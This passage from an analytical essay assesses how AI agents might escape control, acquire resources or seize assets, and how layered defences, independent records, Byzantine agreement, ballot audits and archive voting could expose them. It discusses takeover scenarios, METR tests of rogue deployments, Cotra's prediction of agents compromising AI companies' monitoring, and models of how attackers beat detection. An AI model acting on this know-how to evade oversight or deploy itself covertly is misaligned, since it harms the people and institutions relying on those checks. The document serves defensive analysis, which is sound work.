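An agent that nobody puts in charge of anything might still acquire resources honestly. Karnofsky suggests that AIs with the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders could earn money and use it to buy or rent more hardware. To an observer, this might look like people renting servers to run trading strategies. He also considers a world in which governments keep advanced AI rare, which he quotes Carl Shulman describing as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped in that world would have little competition for computing power.

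Identity checks on customers are an obstacle to this route. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested seven leading models on the component tasks that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The models were good at handling cryptocurrency and at using the websites of companies that rent out computing power, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed a simple "Know Your Customer" test, the kind of identity check that banks run on new clients, and the researchers concluded that AIs would struggle to use ordinary finance "without human enablers". They also expected models to do substantially better on the identity check in future, because better image generators had appeared since the test. A human ally with genuine documents would pass the check in any case.

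In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. They compare such an agent to North Korea, which has stolen billions through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. A sufficiently advanced agent might do the same on a larger scale, run copies of itself in scattered data centres and blackmail people who opposed it. They admit that ChaosGPT, an early agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing.

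North Korea shows that theft can finance a hostile organisation for years without giving it title to anyone's land or companies. The comparison is limited, because cryptocurrency is one of the assets that the argument from records treats as an exception. North Korea also has territory and an army to protect the thieves, while an agent would have to find people or machines to protect its servers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hacked robots might eventually give an agent physical power, and they describe a scenario in which it uses them to kill most people. No register of ownership would prevent that, but the scenario needs far more capable robots than existed when they wrote.

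### How capable the agent would have to be

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* assumes a vastly superhuman adversary. Sabien is also concerned with superintelligence, which he defines as AI that substantially outstrips people in all intellectual capacities, and he wrote in March 2025 that existing systems were nowhere near it. But the handover he describes can begin much sooner, because the systems don't have to hide anything and need only be useful enough that people want to rely on them.

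Karnofsky's case requires AIs of about human skill, in large enough numbers. He estimates their number using figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might require. He supposes that training the first such system takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running each copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or roughly 300 million years. About 300 million copies could then work for a year each, equal to some 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky presents this as a simplified example, set around 2036, not a literal prediction of how such an AI will arrive.

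Coordination matters more to Karnofsky's conclusion than the exact number of AI copies. Buterin expects people to defend themselves with AIs of their own, but Karnofsky assumes that most of those AIs would join the attack. If they did, a balance of power between companies or countries would not protect anyone. But if a large share of them stayed loyal, 300 million copies on one side might face as many on the other. Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would come to cooperate, and he calls his appendix on how they could avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative".

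Tests of recent systems show how close they are to the abilities these arguments require. In February and March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding is a poor guide to what models could do by the end of the year. The companies could also have withdrawn from the exercise without METR disclosing it.

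METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but that performed significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. An agent would need those weaker skills to keep deceiving suspicious staff, but would need them much less to do paid work or accept control that people offered it. Cotra expects the gap in stealth to close quickly. In a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, she predicts that within six months of her writing, leading agents will probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thinks such a deployment could plausibly then grow into a takeover, partly by compromising the company's systems for monitoring its AIs.

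## Whether layers of defence fail independently

An agent trying to falsify a bank's ledger would have to get past a login, limits on what each account may do, software that detects intruders and perhaps a second employee who releases payments. The combined protection of these layers depends on whether they fail for separate reasons.

### How layers multiply

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculates in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) how well independent layers hold up against enormous numbers of attacks. Today's worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, try the same trick everywhere, so defences that stop one copy usually stop them all. If AI made every attempt different, each one would give the attacker another chance to get through.

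Let *n* be the number of layers, and let *p* be the probability that a given layer fails against a given attempt. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability p<sup>n</sup>. It fails with probability 1 − p<sup>n</sup>, and *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>. The chance *L* of at least one breach is therefore:

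L = 1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

Lohn's example uses weak layers that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them let through about one attempt in 4,600, so five attempts have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a breach. With a million attempts against the same ten layers, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But each extra layer cuts an attempt's chance of success by more than half, so 25 layers keep the chance of a breach from a million attempts below one in a thousand. The defender therefore needs only two and a half times as many layers to withstand 200,000 times as many attempts.

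| Layers | Failure rate of each layer | Attempts | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 43% | 1 million | almost 100% |
| 25 | 43% | 1 million | 0.07% |
| 25 | 50% | 1 million | 3% |
| 25 | 60% | 1 million | 94% |

Better attackers are a bigger problem than more attackers. If attempts rise tenfold, the defender needs about three more layers. If AI instead found better tactics, so that each layer failed 60% of the time, the defender would need about 41 layers to get back to one chance in a thousand.

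Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate, which is a cautious assumption. If one layer always holds and another always fails, their average failure rate is 50%, yet together they stop every attack. A layer that fails once in a million attempts protects as well as about 16 independent layers that each fail 43% of the time.

It is harder to say how many layers a real institution has. Lohn lists passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, intrusion detection and restricted permissions, and he counts a layer as failing if it is irrelevant to the attack. A firewall, for example, does not stop a fraudster who persuades a clerk to make a payment. He also concedes that defences slow people down, annoy them and cost money. A bank that required 25 checks on every transfer would lose customers.

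### Time to notice an intruder

Layers can also protect a target by delaying an intruder, even if none stops the intruder for good, because defenders may notice and remove the intruder in the meantime. In Lohn's second model, τ is the time needed to defeat one layer and λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders. The chance of getting past one layer undetected is e<sup>−λτ</sup>, and of getting past all *n* is e<sup>−λτn</sup>.

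If an intruder takes as long to beat a layer as defenders take, on average, to detect an intruder, then λτ is 1 and each layer catches about 63% of the intruders who reach it. At that rate, 21 layers keep the chance that any of a million attacks succeeds below one in a thousand. Keeping it that low against a trillion attacks takes about 35 layers.

Faster computers don't necessarily help attackers in this model. If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same, and defenders are as likely as before to catch any one attack. Attackers can launch more attacks per year, but about 14 more layers would offset a millionfold increase in speed. Defenders are worse off if attackers speed up more than they do. If attackers become twice as fast while defenders get no faster, λτ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the 21 layers that held off a million attacks now let through about 28 of them. Defenders would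 need twice as many layers to compensate.

Lohn thinks it is hard to predict whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Many steps in an attack are already automatic, and phishing has to wait for people to open their messages. Attackers often work slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attacks down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the rate of transfers or locking accounts. If a bank holds a large payment overnight, better AI cannot shorten the delay, but the delay only helps if someone examines the payment before morning.

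### Attackers who learn

An intelligent intruder would remember what worked. In Lohn's third model, an attacker who has beaten a layer can pass it again at will, until the defenders detect the attacker and repair everything. Each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability *p*, so the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking through. Each attempt also carries a probability *d* of detection. With *N* attackers, the chance that at least one defeats every layer undetected is:

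L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)<sup>n(1 − p)/p</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

Lohn works through a case with 15 layers of defence, where each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. An average attacker fails 19 times at each layer, or 285 times in all, and has about one chance in 2.2 million of going unnoticed. If 100,000 attackers try, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 4.4%.

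This protection depends heavily on the detection rate. If defenders notice 2.5% of attempts, the average attacker's chance of staying hidden rises to about one in 1,400, and roughly 73 of the 100,000 get through, so a breach is almost certain. If defenders notice 10%, the risk of a breach falls to about one in 100 million. A bank is unlikely to know its detection rate against a new kind of attacker to within a factor of two, and an error of that size is enough to make a breach almost certain rather than very unlikely.

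The formula also underestimates the chance of a breach, because it assumes every attacker fails the average number of times at each layer. In practice some would break a layer after two or three attempts, and among 100,000 attackers the luckiest are the most likely to get through every layer. Allowing for luck, an attacker gets past each layer undetected with probability p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)), which is about 51%, compared with 38% in Lohn's formula. Over 15 layers, this raises the chance of a breach from 4.4% to about 99%. Lohn's general point still holds, because seven more layers, or 22 in total, would bring the chance back below 5%.

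Lohn assumes that attackers do not pool what they learn, because defenders might overhear them and fix the weakness. Copies of one agent that share a goal would have fewer reasons to keep secrets from each other than competing human criminals do. But Lohn also leaves out a benefit to defenders. When they repair a flaw that one attacker found, they also block everyone else who had found it.

He also considers an extreme case, in which the attacker fails once at each layer, learns exactly how to defeat it, and gets through on the second attempt. This attacker would need only 30 attempts to get through fifteen layers. If each attempt had a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker would have a 21% chance of never being noticed, and the chance that at least one of ten such attackers succeeded would be about 91%.

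In a companion review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He judges the field "too multifaceted for a single answer" and doesn't claim to have shown that defenders will win. One argument for defenders is that an attacker must penetrate every defence. The arguments for attackers include weaknesses that run through whole systems, which undermine the assumption behind all three of his formulas.

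### A weakness that every layer shares

Suppose that with probability *c* there is a flaw that defeats every layer at once, and that the attacker finds it. Otherwise the layers fail independently, as before. The chance of a breach becomes:

L = c + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>)

This risk never falls below *c*, however large *n* becomes. If *c* is 1%, Lohn's 25 layers leave a risk of 1.07% over a million attempts. Adding another 25 layers doubles the cost and inconvenience but reduces the risk only to 1%. Finding and removing the shared flaw would reduce it far more.

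A common-cause failure of this kind could start with an administrator's account that can switch off every alarm, or with a single company that handles logins for both the payment system and its backup. A flaw that affects only some layers also matters. If it defeats 20 of the 25, the remaining five let through about one attempt in 68, which is poor protection against a million attempts.

That last calculation changes if the surviving layers are a phone call and a signature on paper, because an agent cannot ring the same clerk a million times without making the clerk suspicious. Checks that people carry out therefore protect an asset partly by limiting the number of attempts, although a persuasive caller may succeed on the first.

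The same arithmetic applies to independent records. A forger might have to alter three ledgers, with a 1% chance of getting into each. If the ledgers are truly separate, the chance of altering all three is one in a million. If all three run on the same software, and the forger has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw that opens every copy, the chance is at least one in 200. That is at least 5,000 times higher, even though different parties hold the ledgers.

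### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have tested whether separate development produces independent failures. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run together and a voting system accepts the majority's answer, so two correct versions can outvote a faulty one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost mostly limited it to systems where failure would endanger people.

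The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was extremely reliable by itself, but multiple versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

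Programs can fail together more often than independence predicts even if their programmers don't copy each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 tests. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million tests. Instead, they fail together on one difficult input in 100, which is once in 10,000 tests, or 100 times as often. Adding the second program still makes an unnoticed error ten times rarer, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect it to be 1,000 times rarer.

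The result started a long argument. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that supporters of N-version programming had described their work inaccurately. The two said their experiment tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

A later experiment is more encouraging for defenders. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs, written to do the same job, in which testers found 61 distinct faults. Only seven of these, fewer than 12%, showed any tendency to occur together. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Keeping programmers apart cannot prevent such faults, because they all work from the same specification. Banks that build separate systems from one payment standard,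 or from one regulator's instructions, could share faults for the same reason.

Neither experiment can establish how often very reliable systems fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. According to Lohn's formula, one attempt has about seven chances in ten billion of getting through 25 layers. To confirm that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need to see more than four billion independent attempts fail in a row. Nobody will run that many tests on a bank, so the figure depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently and can't be used as evidence for it.

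The experiments also dealt with accidental failures rather than deliberate attacks. A joint failure that occurs in one test out of 10,000 may never affect an ordinary user, but an attacker looks for the inputs that cause it. Random testing therefore tends to understate the danger a shared fault would pose with a capable agent present.

Cheap AI programming has revived interest in the method, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many AI-written implementations of the same specification. This could give institutions more varied software than they could once afford, but if one model writes all the programs, they could share the same flaw. A bank that wanted its backup ledger to fail independently of its main one would do better to have different people and models build it, from a specification already checked for ambiguities.

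### One flaw in many institutions

Most institutions buy the same operating systems, databases and security products, so one flaw can give an attacker access to all of them. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) uses the term *class break* for a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems. His examples include a flaw in an operating system that lets an attacker remotely control every computer running it, and one in internet-connected webcams and video recorders that lets an attacker add them to a huge network of hijacked devices.

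A class break could make forging 500 records little harder than forging one. Someone who forges paper deeds in 500 counties has to deal with 500 offices, but if those offices all keep their registers on the same company's software, a single flaw might give access to every register.

Uniformity also helps defenders, because the company can fix every copy with one update. This helps if the company learns of the flaw before an attacker uses it, and if all 500 offices install the update promptly. Using several suppliers would limit the damage from any one flaw, but it would also give the offices more software to maintain and more flaws to fix.

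Security expert Bruce Schneier does not expect AI to drive humanity extinct. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, however, he considers catastrophic risk from AI and robotics worth worrying about because these systems affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to class breaks. Class breaks can also work against a hostile agent, since its copies would run on similar software and might share a flaw that defenders could use.

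Cryptography creates an even wider dependence. A *digital signature* is a mathematical stamp that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check. Signatures let a bank confirm who sent an instruction and whether anyone has altered it. Two institutions can use different software, staff and buildings and still rely on the same signature scheme.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an improved attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert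 in this branch of cryptography.

The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the estimated work of recovering a private key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and the attack did not affect NIST's other candidates. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no bank or registry had to change anything.

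HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, calls the episode encouraging because the evaluation process worked, and for HAWK it did. Reviewers exist to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, and Anthropic points out that an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But the process protects institutions only when a reviewer finds the flaw first. Had NIST approved HAWK, institutions with entirely separate records might all have come to trust signatures that were weaker than they believed.

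Older schemes have held up better. Anthropic's researchers also tested Mythos on AES, an encryption method that experts have studied since NIST adopted it in 2001. The model improved an attack on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but the attack remained completely impractical and the model did not break the full version. Long public study therefore seems to make a shared foundation safer. Anthropic adds that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve, so AES is a poor guide to how well they would resist attack.

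A shared signature scheme need not be a single point of failure. An institution can sign its most important records under two unrelated schemes, so that a forger must break both. It can also keep copies that don't depend on signatures, such as printouts, which a forger can't alter by exploiting a signature flaw discovered years later.

### What current models can break and prove

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on how well current models can get through a layered defence. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier simulation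 of a small, weakly defended company.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 100,000 runs would cost about $17 million, so a well-funded attacker could afford as many runs as Lohn considers.

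The test had important limits, though. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with attacks. A configuration mistake gave the models better starting access to the network than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the old equipment found in most companies, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. Zorz notes that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

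Most importantly, no person or AI system investigated alarms or removed the intruder, although software on the machines could block suspicious programs automatically. In Lohn's model of attackers who learn, this amounts to a detection rate of zero, which means an attacker eventually gets through any number of layers. The result is strong evidence that current models can defeat hardened layers one after another, but it doesn't show how often a competent security team would stop them first.

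The running times give a rough idea of how much such a team might matter. If the team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder each hour (an invented figure), a 42.6-hour run would have about a 1% chance of going unnoticed, and a 15.4-hour run about a 20% chance. The newer model's speed would then help it far more in a defended network than in AISI's test, where a slower run only cost more money. A real intruder might also have to work more slowly to stay hidden.

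AISI's results also cast doubt on Lohn's treatment of attempts as independent. Two models always succeeded and the third always failed, so the model's skill seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts. Copies of the same model probably share many ideas and oversights, so a million copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts. This dependence helps defenders until a better model arrives, at which point all of its copies may get through.

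AI also lets defenders remove flaws from the software itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs share. A computer can check each step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust that Claude got them right. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

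Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for crashes, while a proof covers every input within its scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test software libraries. They show that each program will finish without a crash or a memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Intruders can often use memory errors to take control of a computer.

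A proof can reduce *p* in Lohn's first formula to zero for one type of attack on one component. If that component is a library used by thousands of institutions, the proof also removes a possible class break from all of them. Extra layers could not do this, because a flaw in a shared library may affect every layer that uses it.

But the proofs share assumptions. They describe the code running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, which most servers do not use. If that model misdescribes the real machine, the error could affect all 239 guarantees at once. The proofs also don't cover mistakes outside the code, such as the configuration error that gave the models extra access to Zero Energy. A bank could run only verified software and still give one administrator's account control over both its ledger and its backups.

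## How a second record exposes a false one

An administrator who controls a ledger and its backups can rewrite both, but not a record that somebody else keeps. If the administrator changes the ledger, it will no longer match the outside record. Researchers studying accounting systems, computer reliability, elections and library archives have worked out what such a mismatch can reveal and how many records it takes to decide which one is wrong.

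### Rules for changing a record

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers dealt mainly with keeping information secret. Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses that handle assets care more about *integrity*, meaning that their data are correct and no one has changed them improperly. Their paper turned ordinary bookkeeping practice into rules for computers.

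Under these rules, staff can change the data only by running approved procedures, which Clark and Wilson call *well-formed transactions*. A transfer procedure, for example, takes £500 from one account and adds £500 to another, so the books still balance. A clerk who can run only that procedure cannot raise one balance without lowering another. The system also logs every change in a file that programs can add to but not erase.

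Clark and Wilson combine this with *separation of duties*, a form of dual control that spreads the steps of a transaction among several people. When a company buys equipment, one employee places the order, another records the delivery, and a third pays after matching both against the supplier's invoice. Getting the company to pay for goods that never arrived requires more than one of them to cooperate. The person who approves a procedure also isn't allowed to run it, so a dishonest programmer can't approve a crooked procedure and then use it.

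The computer enforces these rules, so an intruder with full control of it can bypass them. The company can still check its data against physical things. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text, explains that a stock list or ledger represents something physical, so staff can check it by counting the stock or cash. If the list shows 1,000 servers and a count finds 940, the company knows something is wrong, even if all the files on the computer agree with each other. It doesn't yet know whether a thief took 60 servers or a forger added 60 entries to the list.

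### When some record-keepers lie

Nobody can count bank deposits this way, because a deposit is only an entry. A bank has to compare its entry with what other parties report, and some of them may be mistaken or lying. When two records disagree, at least one is false, but the mismatch doesn't show which. A third record can break the tie if everyone sees all three. For example, if two genuine paper copies and a forgery are on a table, everyone can see that the genuine copies match and the forgery differs.

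Computers that exchange messages have a harder problem, because a dishonest party can tell different parties different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a puzzle about generals who must agree whether to attack a city, although some of them are traitors. The same puzzle arises when a land registrar sends the name of a house's new owner to two archives, A and B, which must record the same name. Suppose the registrar tells A that the owner is Smith, but B tells A that the registrar said Jones.

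A can't tell whether B is lying or the registrar sent out two different names. If the registrar is honest, A should record Smith, so A has to side with the registrar whenever B's report conflicts with the registrar's. B has to follow the same policy. But then a dishonest registrar can make the archives record different owners by sending Smith to A and Jones to B.

A third archive, C, solves the problem. The archives tell each other which name the registrar sent them, and each records the name that the majority reports. If B lies, A still has Smith from the registrar and C. If the registrar lies and sends out three different names, the three honest archives all end up with the same list of names and no majority, so they fall back on the same rule, such as leaving the old owner in place.

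In general, agreement despite *f* liars requires at least 3*f* + 1 parties, which means four parties for one liar and seven for two. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the three-party case. If six parties could withstand two liars, then three parties could withstand one by each playing the part of two of the six, which is impossible. The number of messages their method needs also rises quickly, from 9 with four parties to 156 with seven.

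Signatures remove the need for extra parties. If the registrar signs each entry, B can't forge one that names Jones. If A receives two conflicting entries with valid signatures, it knows the registrar signed both. Three parties can then cope with one liar, and with enough rounds of messages the honest parties agree no matter how many liars there are.

This works only if nobody can forge an honest party's signature. Lamport and colleagues concede that no scheme can guarantee that, because a signature is only data and a faulty machine could produce the right data by chance. Designers can make that chance tiny, but a flaw like the one in HAWK, or theft of the registrar's key, would remove the protection.

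The formula also counts every party that an attacker controls as a liar. Seven archives can tolerate two liars, so a common-cause failure that gives one intruder control of three archives breaks the guarantee.

### Paper that software cannot change

Some American touchscreen voting machines stored votes only electronically, so officials had no second record to compare with the machine's count. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a test that such machines fail. They call a system *software-independent* if any change to the outcome caused by an unnoticed bug or alteration in its software can be detected. Paper ballots counted by a scanner pass the test because, if the scanner miscounts, officials can find out by counting the paper.

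Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can detect a wrong result and correct it without rerunning the election, for instance because the law accepts the paper as the official ballot. If the paper only lets them detect the error, the system is weakly software-independent. Ownership records differ in the same way. A customer's old statement may convince a bank that its ledger is wrong without establishing what the balance should now be.

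Rivest and Wack consider testing some of the machines on election day a poor substitute for paper records, because a test may miss a fault or reveal one without showing whether it changed the outcome. One system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Rivest and Wack think testing would probably not have caught the problem.

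They also recommended against accepting a second electronic record from a different manufacturer's system. The voter would still depend on software to check both records, and a rule requiring different manufacturers would be hard to enforce. Paper doesn't solve the first problem for every voter, because a blind voter may need software to read the ballot back.

### How many ballots to check

Software independence makes an error detectable, but officials still have to check for it. Counting every ballot by hand is expensive. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how a much smaller count can provide strong evidence. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop once the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and otherwise continue until they have counted every ballot. The *risk limit* is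 the largest chance that they will stop early when the reported outcome is wrong. At a 10% limit, they have at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

The most efficient kind, a comparison audit, checks each sampled ballot against the machine's own record of that ballot. Let *m* be the winner's margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. At a 10% risk limit, auditors who find no discrepancies can stop after *n* ballots, where:

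n ≥ 4.8/m

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 51,000 votes for one candidate and 49,000 for the other. The margin is 2,000 votes, or 2%, so *m* is 0.02 and the auditors need to check 240 ballots. With a 5% margin they would need to check 96.

A rough calculation shows why 240 ballots are enough. If the reported winner didn't win, the machines must have made errors worth at least 2,000 votes. Counting a loser's vote for the winner shifts the margin by two, so at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total, must have been miscounted. The chance that 240 random draws miss all of them is at most 0.99<sup>240</sup>, or about 9%, which is just within the limit. The size of the electorate hardly matters, because if ten million people voted and the margin was still 2%, a false result would still require errors on at least 1% of the ballots.

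Discrepancies make the audit longer. With a 2% margin, each sampled ballot that the machines switched from the loser to the winner adds 350 ballots to the number auditors must check. If 1% of all ballots were switched this way, auditors would find one about every 100 ballots. The number left to check would grow faster than they could count, and they would very probably end up counting every ballot by hand. A smaller error, such as counting a blank ballot for the winner, adds 70 ballots.

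Some machines keep no record of individual ballots, so auditors can only tally the votes in their sample and see whether the winner is clearly ahead. Lindeman and Stark estimate how many ballots this takes on average when the reported vote shares are right. The table shows their estimates alongside the results of the comparison formula for a two-candidate race in which every ballot is valid.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots to check with machine records | Ballots to check without them |
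|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 24 | 120 |
| 55% | 10% | 48 | 480 |
| 52% | 4% | 120 | 3,860 |

In a close race, having a second record of each ballot cuts the work by a factor of about 32.

Officials already run audits of this type across whole states. In November 2024, Pennsylvania officials checked 55 randomly chosen batches of ballots in 32 counties and found seven discrepancies, the largest of which changed two votes, according to the state's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*. The state says such discrepancies typically come from hand-count mistakes or unclear marks. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but as far as the audit showed, nobody had tampered with the count, so it didn't test whether the method can catch a forger.

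A bank could use similar arithmetic to look for mass falsification. If a forger had altered 500 of a million accounts, auditors would need to compare about 4,600 randomly chosen accounts with customers' own records to have a 90% chance of finding at least one forgery. If the forger had altered only one account, auditors would need to check 900,000. Random sampling is therefore much better at exposing large-scale seizure than a single theft, which the account holder has to notice.

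### Which paper deserves trust

An audit compares the machines' count with the paper records, so it works only if those records are right. They must exist before anyone tampers with the count, voters must check them, and officials must keep them safe. A printout made from a machine's memory after the election would only copy the falsified votes.

Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark themselves, because voters may not read a slip that a machine prints, and printers jam or run out of paper. Before the audit, officials should also compare the reported number of ballots with a list of how many are in each box, and check that staff followed the rules for storing them. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, altered or lost ballots.

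Stark (2024) applies that warning to the 2020 presidential election in Georgia, arguing that unrecoverable errors undermined the value of the recounts and audits. He objects to the quality of the evidence, and writes that no procedure can limit the risk of certifying a wrong result without a trustworthy record of the vote. He adds that a sound audit of one contest doesn't confirm the results of the others on the ballot. Ek et al. (2025) likewise say these audits rely on a "demonstrably trustworthy" record.

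### Slow repair in a library archive

Libraries used to own paper copies of academic journals. When the journals moved online, many libraries began paying for access to the publisher's copy instead, with no guarantee that it would stay available or unchanged. The LOCKSS project (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) gives each library its own copy on a cheap computer, and the computers compare their copies with one another.

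Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, designed a new version of these checks and simulated an attacker who tries to replace a journal's contents in as many libraries as possible without anyone noticing. The checks work as follows:

1. About every three months, a library's computer invites 20 others to vote, choosing them at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with. Each voter computes a *hash* of its own copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
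2. If all 20 vote and at least 17 match the library's copy, the library keeps it.
3. If three or fewer match, the computer treats its own copy as damaged. It fetches a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed and checks the votes again.
4. If between four and 16 match, the computer raises an alarm and the librarians investigate.

Ordinary disk errors rarely set off the alarm because they damage different copies in different ways, so the sound copies easily outvote the damaged ones. A forger has to get the same false text into many copies, which tends to split the vote and set off the alarm.

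To change a sound copy quietly, the attacker must control at least 17 of the 20 voters. If a third of the computers on the library's list are hostile, a random draw will include that many about once in 350,000 polls. If half are hostile, it happens about once in 780. Polls with fewer votes are easier to capture. In a poll with the minimum of ten votes, the attacker needs only seven. If half the list is hostile, that happens about one time in six.

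The attacker in the simulation starts by behaving honestly, sometimes for years, while its computers gradually fill the libraries' lists by recommending one another. The libraries counter this with *churn*, which means adding names of institutions that their own staff know. The amount of churn mattered a great deal.

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 libraries and gave the attacker unlimited computing power, unlimited false identities and knowledge of all the system's settings. The attacker instantly took over some libraries, and could then spend up to 20 years preparing and 10 years attacking. They counted the damage as irrecoverable once more than half of all copies were bad. When libraries refreshed 10% of their lists through churn, an attacker who began with up to 34% of the libraries never caused irrecoverable damage. An attacker who began with 35% to 40% succeeded in at most 12%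 of runs.

Readers were also fairly safe from bad copies. An attacker who started with control of 34% of the libraries raised a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by only 2.7 percentage points beyond the effect of the initial takeover. An attacker who started with 8% needed more than 16 years of preparation and another year of attack to corrupt a further 0.8% of the copies.

The system resists so well partly because it is slow. A library replaces its copy only after a poll that it has called itself, so the attacker has to wait for each victim. Each poll also deliberately requires about six hours of computation, which makes it harder to flood the system with false votes. A library that has accepted the false copy keeps voting for it in every poll. Once more than three such libraries take part in a poll that the attacker can't control, the split vote raises an alarm. A capable AI agent could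 plan better than a human attacker, but it would still have to wait for each library to call a poll.

The chance of catching the attacker in time falls to about 37% when there is little churn and the attacker starts with 40% of the libraries. The simulation also fixes the share of libraries that the attacker takes over by force. A flaw that opened most libraries at once would defeat the voting, so the design calls for several independent versions of the software. Maniatis and colleagues also did not show that their attacker used the best possible strategy.

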